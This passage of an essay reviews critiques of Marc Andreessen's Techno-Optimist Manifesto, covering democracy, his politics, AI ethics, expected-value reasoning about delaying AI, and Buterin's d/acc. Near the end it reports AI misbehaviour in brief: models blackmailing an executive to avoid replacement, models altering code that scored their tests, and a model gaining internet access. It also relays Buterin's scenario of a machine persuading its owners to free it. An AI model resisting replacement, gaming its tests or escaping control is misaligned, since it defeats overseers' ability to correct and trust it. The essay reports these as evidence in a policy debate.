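Klein's best evidence is about energy. He agrees with Andreessen that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power, but notes that it has run into similar trouble in countries with very different rules. He suggests that Andreessen leaves out the great advances in solar, wind and battery power because public policy helped to produce them, which would make heroes of the people Andreessen treats as villains. The omission is hard to explain otherwise, since Andreessen promises unlimited clean energy.

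Klein also grants that the left undervalues ambition and individual achievement. His practical objection is that Andreessen's contempt will turn the public against growth, which may slow the technological progress the manifesto calls for.

### Whether Andreessen wants less democracy

LaFrance accuses Silicon Valley's leaders of "authoritarian technocracy". She explains that the word technocracy entered politics after the First World War, when some scientists and engineers in New York wanted a technical elite to replace representative government. She thinks today's executives have achieved something similar online, where they set rules for billions of people who never elected them. Andreessen attacks experts as "unelected, and unaccountable", and LaFrance replies that the description fits him.

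That reply is fair, but technocracy is an odd name for Andreessen's position. The engineers of the 1920s and 1930s wanted experts to plan the economy. Andreessen, following Hayek, thinks planners can't know enough to do it, and he quotes Richard Feynman's remark that science is "the belief in the ignorance of experts". LaFrance also shortens Andreessen's list of enemies to make him sound more radical. She says it includes "institutions" and "tradition", but he named institutions that have decayed and *blind* deference to tradition.

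In The Conversation, the historian Hallam Stevens also calls the manifesto technocratic, but he misreads the passage he relies on. He says Andreessen claims to believe in democracy but really argues for a technocracy based on economic, cultural and military strength. Andreessen mentions those three kinds of strength to explain how liberal democracies become powerful enough to resist "their autocratic rivals". He says nothing there about who should govern inside a democracy.

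Stevens also accuses Andreessen of having a colonial outlook. He cites the manifesto's talk of mapping uncharted territory and bringing home the spoils, and its claim that "smart societies outperform less smart ones", which he considers social Darwinism. The imagery is certainly imperial, but the frontier is technological, and Andreessen says the urge to gain territory can go into building things instead. He also wants to spread intelligence as widely as possible and to raise poor countries to the energy use of rich ones, which no colonial power set out to do.

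Andreessen's explicit statements about government are mostly liberal. He lists authoritarianism as an enemy and says that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". Bertrand Russell, one of his patron saints, was a socialist who went to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War and later wrote an essay attacking the intellectual ancestors of fascism, including Nietzsche. Brad DeLong, also on the list, worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. But the list also includes Vilfredo Pareto and James Burnham, who both argued that a small elite rules every society, whatever its constitution says. They are better evidence for the critics than Marinetti is, because they wrote about government. Still, the list is too mixed to prove much either way.

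Andreessen also calls technology "the ultimate open society" because, he says, anyone with a cheap laptop can contribute, whatever their race, religion or sex. The phrase recalls Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, a defence of democracy published in 1945. But citizens of Popper's open society can remove their rulers, while Andreessen describes only the freedom to contribute. A programmer in Lagos may be free to write software for a large platform and still have no say in how it treats Nigerians.

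This suggests a better argument for the critics. Andreessen never calls for a dictator, but he treats most public attempts to restrain technology as illegitimate. Voters who want a safety test, an environmental standard or a slower pace are, on his account, suffering from *ressentiment* or helping to kill people. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They compare the manifesto with texts by two research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. They say that Andreessen praises human agency but accepts markets and invention as the only route to prosperity and dismisses collective control as inferior.

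Andreessen could point to his quotation from the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is open and "not predetermined". Oldenburg and Papyshev also find the same habit in the other two texts. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments stop the most advanced AI, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities take control of research. If all three texts leave voters only one acceptable choice, the habit isn't limited to the right or to billionaires.

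*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) gives some support to LaFrance's word "extremist". Pérez-Urbina coded the sentences of 14 texts by seven people who run or fund AI companies. One score is the weighted count of sentences that show excessive faith in technology, minus the count of those that challenge it. Another measures how evenly a text divides between the two. Andreessen's manifesto and his June essay both scored as extreme and one-sided. Ten of the 14 texts combine a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress, so the faith itself was common. The scoring is flawed, however, because it counts a reasoned rebuttal of a worry about AI as faith in technology, at half the weight of a flat dismissal. Anyone who argues against such worries will therefore look more extreme.

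Evgeny Morozov, a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley, focuses more on Andreessen's power than on what he wrote. In The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, he calls Andreessen, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others "oligarch-intellectuals". He says they first claim to report where technology is going anyway, then demand laws and sacrifices to suit the forecast. Earlier magnates paid think tanks to make their case, but these men write it themselves, own shares in the platforms that spread it and invest in companies that profit if their predictions come true. On this view the manifesto would matter even if its content were harmless, because few other writers can finance their own predictions. This is a persuasive reason to scrutinise Andreessen, but it isn't evidence of what he believes about democracy.

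### A conservative reading

Yuval Levin, a conservative political writer, liked about half of the manifesto, though a conservative might have been expected to like all of it if it were simply reactionary. *For Whom Shall We Build?* (Levin, 2024) welcomes Andreessen's two calls to build as an answer to despair. Levin thinks Americans have stopped preparing for the future because they always expect a disaster first, such as a climate catastrophe or the end of democracy. He also finds humility in the manifesto, since Andreessen says he takes people as they are and rejects utopia. Klein read the same text as the work of an admirer of the superman, and each man can cite passages that support his reading.

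Levin mainly objects that Andreessen has cause and effect backwards. Andreessen expects technology to create abundance and abundance to lead to more people. Levin thinks people come first, because a society builds for the future only when it cares about those who will live in it. He sees falling birth rates as a deeper sign of lost confidence than slow technological progress, and says America most needs to build families and communities.

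He also argues that an economy needs workers and customers, so relying on technology alone for growth can work for a while but not over generations. Andreessen's own manifesto supports this point, since it borrows the economist Julian Simon's claim that more people produce more new ideas. If so, a shrinking population should eventually slow invention. In the economist Charles Jones's models, living standards stop rising when the population keeps falling. Andreessen would probably answer that AI can supply the missing ideas, but that would contradict his description of people as "the ultimate resource".

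Levin calls the claim that slowing AI is murder "embarrassing moral imbecility", and says that caring for the next generation does, in rare cases, require slowing technology down. Andreessen, by contrast, names no case in the manifesto in which slowing down would be right.

### "Not a political philosophy" and Andreessen's later politics

Andreessen's claim that techno-optimism is a material philosophy and not a political one makes sense as he explains it. He argues that wealth gives people more freedom to choose a religion, a politics and a way of life, and that techno-optimists may be on the left or the right. In Fortune, Meyer rejected the disclaimer, arguing that the course of a society's progress is "inherently political". He said ideas such as sustainability and risk management needn't stop technology and can help a society decide which way it should go. Andreessen treats those decisions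 as obstacles, which is itself a political position.

The disclaimer is familiar in Silicon Valley. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* quotes the historian Fred Turner, who said in 2017 that accelerationism there belongs to a movement that hopes to "get rid of 'left' and 'right'" by getting technology right. Yeomans (2026), in *Articulating the Future*, a master's thesis on what makes the manifesto persuasive, links such texts to elites' political identities.

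Andreessen had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, but in July 2024 he and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump. They complained about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its plans for AI and its proposal to tax unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of shares that the owner hasn't sold. According to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the New York Times also gave a proposed tax on billionaires as a reason for the switch. But on *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, the journalist Bethany McLean quoted a New Republic article that says taxes and regulation are only part of the explanation.

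After the election, Andreessen helped recruit staff for the new administration. The Ideas Letter reports that he had backed New Founding, a Christian fund that supports Trump's movement, and 1789 Capital, which invests against the ESG standards he had listed as an enemy. In July 2025 the Washington Post published messages from a private group chat in which he said universities were going to "pay the price". A month later a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, which backs candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI laws.

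Elizabeth Spiers, who writes for The Nation, draws the strongest conclusion from these connections. In her 2026 column *The Anti-Intellectualism of Silicon Valley Elites*, she calls Yarvin a favourite of Andreessen's and says the men who run the technology industry dislike liberal democracy because educated citizens are harder to control. The column is about Andreessen and his circle and doesn't discuss the manifesto. She also cites no statement in which Andreessen asks for Yarvin's form of government, and he could enjoy Yarvin's company or jokes without wanting it.

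Some of this conduct helps to interpret the 2023 text. The investments against ESG and the campaign against AI laws follow directly from its list of enemies, so Andreessen evidently meant that list as a programme and not just as provocation. a16z has also re-aired his discussion of the text with Horowitz, which suggests he hasn't disowned it.

Andreessen's support for Trump is much harder to read back into his manifesto. He had praised David Ricardo, who made the classic case for free trade, while Trump campaigned in 2024 on a tariff on nearly all imports, so nobody could have predicted the endorsement from the manifesto's economics. Andreessen had also written that liberal democracies safeguard liberty, but he decided that taxes, cryptocurrency and AI mattered more than Trump's attempt to overturn the result of the 2020 election. That is a reason to doubt how much he cared about the liberal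 passages by 2024, but he could have meant them when he wrote them. Marinetti's case is simpler because he praised war in print in 1909, ten years before he joined Mussolini, so readers could already see what he thought of it.

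## Objections from people who work on AI safety and ethics

Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among its enemies. Many people who work in these fields replied that they were optimists too. They disputed his claim that slowing AI is murder, and several argued that AI differs from earlier inventions in ways he ignores. Andreessen answered some of these objections in interviews that autumn, where he was noticeably more moderate than in the manifesto.

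### Being called an enemy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies and often criticizes the industry, replied on X that he was "a techno-optimist, too". He said optimism means finding and addressing risks so that the promised benefits arrive, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) quotes him and compares Andreessen with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who spoke at a conference the day after the manifesto came out. Both men thought safety concerns shouldn't stop companies from releasing new technology, and both said humanity needs abundant intelligence and energy. Altman caused far less outcry, so some of the anger at Andreessen was probably about his manners. Marcus's point still holds, because companies that treat critics as enemies will learn about fewer problems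 before those problems reach customers.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* argues that Andreessen would have made a powerful case had he stopped before the list. It notes that a16z has a written code of ethics and that Meta, on whose board Andreessen sat, employed a large trust and safety workforce. Axios takes his quotation marks around the twelve names to mean he thinks companies and governments have taken sound ideas too far. It worries that less scrupulous people could use the list as cover, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, then on trial for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried is an awkward example because he neglected risk management in his own business but was also a major funder of work on existential risk.

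VentureBeat says the list shocked Silicon Valley, and reports that the journalist Ben Collins linked it to a16z's recent move into military technology. 404 Media accuses Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since hardly anybody opposes technology itself. Its writer likes technologies such as hammers and indoor plumbing, but wants users and governments, as well as investors, to have a say in how companies deploy AI.

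Trust and safety workers had reason to be upset by the list, because Twitter, Meta and other companies had cut their teams over the previous year. Mike Masnick, who has written about online moderation for decades, replied in Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023). He generally agrees with 60 to 70% of what Andreessen says and finds the rest "confusingly simplistic". In his headline, he calls moving fast and breaking things "the opposite of tech optimism".

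### The ethics camp and the June essay

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and poor conditions for the workers who label its data. Many distrust the existential-risk camp, which they accuse of drawing attention away from these harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group that camp with the accelerationists under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share a hope that advanced technology will transform humanity and, in most versions, spread it through space. Torres has described the fight between accelerationists and "doomers" as a family dispute, because both want that future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone before it arrives.

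Andreessen half accepted the label, putting "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile in 2023. His manifesto fits it in places, since he hopes that far more than 50 billion people will eventually live on Earth and other planets. But the people grouped under the acronym disagree about what governments should do. Effective altruists fund much of the research on existential risk, which Andreessen calls part of a campaign against life, and some of them want to stop the projects he invests in. Gebru and Torres could answer that whichever side wins, a small group of technologists would still decide the future.

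The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* discusses Gebru and Torres's idea and treats Andreessen as part of a second, more worldly wave of transhumanism. It also makes a good criticism of his "Baptists and Bootleggers" argument, which sorts his opponents into believers and profiteers and leaves no place for people who expect to lose from AI, such as the workers who train and moderate it. The article often helps explain the manifesto, but it replies to *Why AI Will Save the World*, which it calls his most recent post.

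Readers have confused the two texts in other cases. The encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to the manifesto with counterarguments and that Andreessen then blocked him on Twitter. But Patel was answering Andreessen's earlier essay, which SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) reported on the day it came out, 6 June. Patel's post, "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", appeared that same month, and the manifesto wasn't published until October. The difference matters because the June essay gave reasons for thinking that AI won't turn on people, which a critic could test one by one, while the manifesto repeated the conclusion without them.

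### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis called the manifesto's line about murder "an obvious truth" and invited Andreessen to defend it. Andreessen relied on the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who argued in 1850 that people judge a policy by its visible effects and forget the unseen ones. Andreessen said unseen deaths, such as those of patients whose medicine came ten years late, are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

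Andreessen's example of caution killing people was nuclear power. Millions of people die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels people burn at home, and he blamed these deaths on the failure to spread modern energy. This isn't a good example, because most of those households lack a grid connection or a clean stove, and more American reactors would not have given them either. Germany better shows that caution can kill. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that its decision to close reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal and polluted the air.

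But Bastiat's argument about unseen effects also applies to the benefits of caution. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug went on to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries. Nobody can identify the American children she spared, just as nobody can identify Andreessen's patients, but an honest count has to include both groups.

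Suppose AI would save 1 million lives a year, and a law delays it by one year, so 1 million people die whom AI would have saved. Suppose also that AI has some chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that the extra year allows researchers to make it safer. The delay saves as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the reduction would have to be 0.125 points. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough. Anyone who also counts the people who would have been born later will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

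These thresholds are low, but a delay might not reduce the risk at all. Researchers may need to study more advanced systems before they can learn to control them. If one country pauses, a less careful one may take the lead, which would make things worse. Suppose that a year's delay has a one-in-five chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 percentage points and otherwise changes nothing. On average, the delay would lower the risk by 0.01 points and save 800,000 lives, fewer than the million that would be lost because of it.

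The result therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would reduce that danger. Experts disagree widely about both. Andreessen's sentence about murder makes sense only if a delay would reduce the danger barely or not at all, and the manifesto gives no argument for that. People who want a pause also need to show that their particular law would lower the risk of extinction, which doesn't follow from the risk being high.

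### The techno-optimist's fallacy

The policy writer Matthew Yglesias spent part of 2023 drafting an attack on what he called "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". He explains in Slow Boring that he kept giving up because he couldn't believe anyone actually committed it, and then the manifesto appeared. The fallacy is to infer that each new technology is good from the true premise that technology has, on balance, improved human life enormously. Some technologies can be harmful even if the overall effect is positive, and Yglesias mentions cigarettes, crack cocaine and the more efficient production of fentanyl.

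Yglesias supports growth, and he is angry at activists in the 1970s who he thinks did great damage by making nuclear power too expensive. But he says nuclear power still needs some regulation, because somebody has to store the waste. On AI, he asks readers to imagine that aliens with advanced technology will land tomorrow. Most people would be both excited and frightened. The history of invention would not reassure them much, since ships that could cross the Atlantic were a great advance but harmed the people already living on the other side.

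Andreessen never wrote that every technology is good. A reader who commented on the article described his view better, saying that some technologies are harmful, but activists and officials are bad at telling which, so society shouldn't let them decide. Andreessen told Pethokoukis something very similar. He called the precautionary principle a "universal solvent" because an opponent can argue that anything new could cause harm.

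Another Slow Boring reader compared the fallacy to the "dial of progress", a phrase the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz used in June 2023 to explain why intelligent people were dismissing the dangers of AI so quickly. These people may think the public can only turn progress as a whole up or down. If so, a rule against one dangerous technology also strengthens the people who block housing and power stations, so a sensible person might oppose the rule even if they believe the danger is real.

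Karpf's objection that technology isn't a dial applies here too, and history mostly supports him. Governments banned leaded petrol and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while the computer industry grew quickly. Distrust of regulators is a much better argument than the fallacy, but Andreessen would also have to show that companies racing one another for a huge market will judge the danger better than officials do.

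### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a 10,000-word reply, "My techno-optimism", on 27 November 2023. He accepts much of the manifesto. Roberts (2023) notes in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* that Buterin thinks fear and excessive regulation have held back fields such as biotechnology. Buterin also says that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful. He blames the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s for helping inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilizations in India.

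Buterin makes an exception for AI. He thinks it is better described as "a new type of mind" that may overtake humans and replace them as the planet's dominant species. People who dismiss its dangers usually treat it as one more technology, like the railway. But very few events in history are comparable to the arrival of a new type of mind, so the good record of past inventions is weak evidence about AI.

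Buterin also considers outcomes short of extinction, including people losing control to machines. To show how this could happen, he asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time, most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free, and a superintelligent machine could do the same to its owners. He argues that competition would also erode human control, because societies that let machines decide would outperform those that didn't. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, finds this plausible but too broad. He points out that chess computers have been far better than people for years, yet people still run the world championship.

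Buterin also fears what people could do with AI that obeys them. OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he thinks a ruling group no larger than that could use similar tools to watch and control a country. With an army of robots, a dictator would no longer need soldiers who are willing to fight.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants developers to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, particularly those that work without a powerful central authority. His examples include vaccines and better indoor air against pandemics, and software that programmers can prove secure. His model is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult but didn't prevent trade. He thinks d/acc will appeal to engineers more than a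 demand to stop, because it gives them something profitable to build.

Buterin admits that defensive technology doesn't by itself solve the problem of superintelligence. Some people want one international body to build it. Buterin ran nine polls on Twitter, and in each, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everybody to a ten-year monopoly for any single group. As Nielsen says, this proves little, since Buterin's followers like cryptocurrency and could be expected to dislike central control. Others want many competing AIs to keep one another in check, but Buterin thinks the strongest would pull ahead. He hopes instead for tools that extend human thinking, and eventually for direct connections between brains and computers.

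Nielsen, a physicist who admires the essay, has harder questions about d/acc itself. He asks how to tell defence from attack, given that countries with nuclear weapons often call them defensive. He also asks who will pay for safety. Safety is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so companies supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Smith saw the same gap in Nordhaus's 2% figure, and it is a particular problem for d/acc because the plan relies on developers choosing to build defences.

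According to Coinlive, Buterin proposed in January 2025 that the users, deployers and developers of AI be made legally liable for harm, which would partly answer Nielsen by making carelessness more expensive. He also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" through controls in industrial computer hardware, for use if liability proves too weak.

Nielsen's most serious doubt is about what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could destroy civilization and that people don't yet know how to make. Societies have dealt with earlier dangers, such as acid rain and the ozone hole, by noticing the damage and responding, but that approach fails if the first mistake is fatal. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he thinks the only safe course may be never to discover them, and neither Buterin nor Andreessen has a plan for that.

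### What Andreessen answered

In October 2023, a listener to Andreessen's podcast with Horowitz had already raised a version of this question, asking the two men what "effective pessimism" would look like. Andreessen conceded that people have used almost every technology, starting with fire, for both good and bad. He said optimists support new technology and deal with problems as they arise, while pessimists tend to become angrier and more extreme until they favour "draconian" policies. He thought this path ended in the "dangerous pessimist", and blamed such people for stopping nuclear power.

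Andreessen also told listeners to be sceptical when AI researchers predict disaster, because inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. He said Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph to listen to sermons, but they bought jazz records instead. The warning is fair, but Andreessen is an inventor too, so it applies equally to his forecast that AI will cure diseases and prevent car crashes. Inventors' poor foresight is also a reason to test products before selling them.

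Andreessen then recalled Robert Oppenheimer's visit to Harry Truman after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He said the decision about the bomb belonged to Truman, the elected president, not to the physicist who had helped build it. That is a good democratic principle. It also implies that an elected government may slow AI down even if the people building it disagree, and it is hard to see how using that authority could be murder.

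Andreessen said of the large questions raised by new technology that "we figure them out as we go", and that the alternative is to do nothing new. But there are other choices, since companies try their systems on a few people first and regulators approve drugs in stages. Figuring things out along the way has worked well where mistakes were survivable. Buterin and Nielsen doubt that all mistakes with AI will be, and Andreessen didn't address that possibility.

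Horowitz said that even the more thoughtful critics had misread the manifesto as a call to leave technology unchecked. Crime has existed on the internet since its early days, he said, and "we keep working on that". Trust and safety teams do much of this work. If Horowitz described his partner's view correctly, Andreessen should not have included trust and safety in the manifesto's list of enemies.

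Andreessen complained that most of the attacks were on him rather than his ideas, and said he would like "a better class of critic". Five weeks later, Buterin published an essay that met that request about as well as any could. a16z has since published a debate between Buterin and Verdon, the e/acc founder Andreessen put first among his heroes.

### Later evidence

In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation from June, Andreessen still argued that many of the biggest barriers to AI are institutional, such as regulation and policy, rather than technological.

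A new drug gives Andreessen some support. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a scarring of the lungs that often kills within five years of diagnosis. In a small trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. A drug with results like these usually needs years of further testing, so many patients will die before they could get it. Andreessen says people overlook deaths like these. However, the delay comes from clinical trials rather than a law on AI, and the trials are required because promising drugs often fail.

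His critics also have better evidence than they had in 2023. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which leading models, acting as assistants at a fictional company, often blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. The same year METR, an independent evaluator, found that some models cheated on its tests, for example by altering the code that timed or scored their work.

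None of this shows that AI will cause extinction. A defender could say that testers found the faults so that companies can fix them, much as Andreessen predicted.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. On the assumed figure of a million lives a year, holding back all of AI's benefits for those eleven days would lead to about 30,000 deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 265,000 would be expected to save as many lives. The real toll of the pause was surely much smaller, because it covered only one company's newest models.
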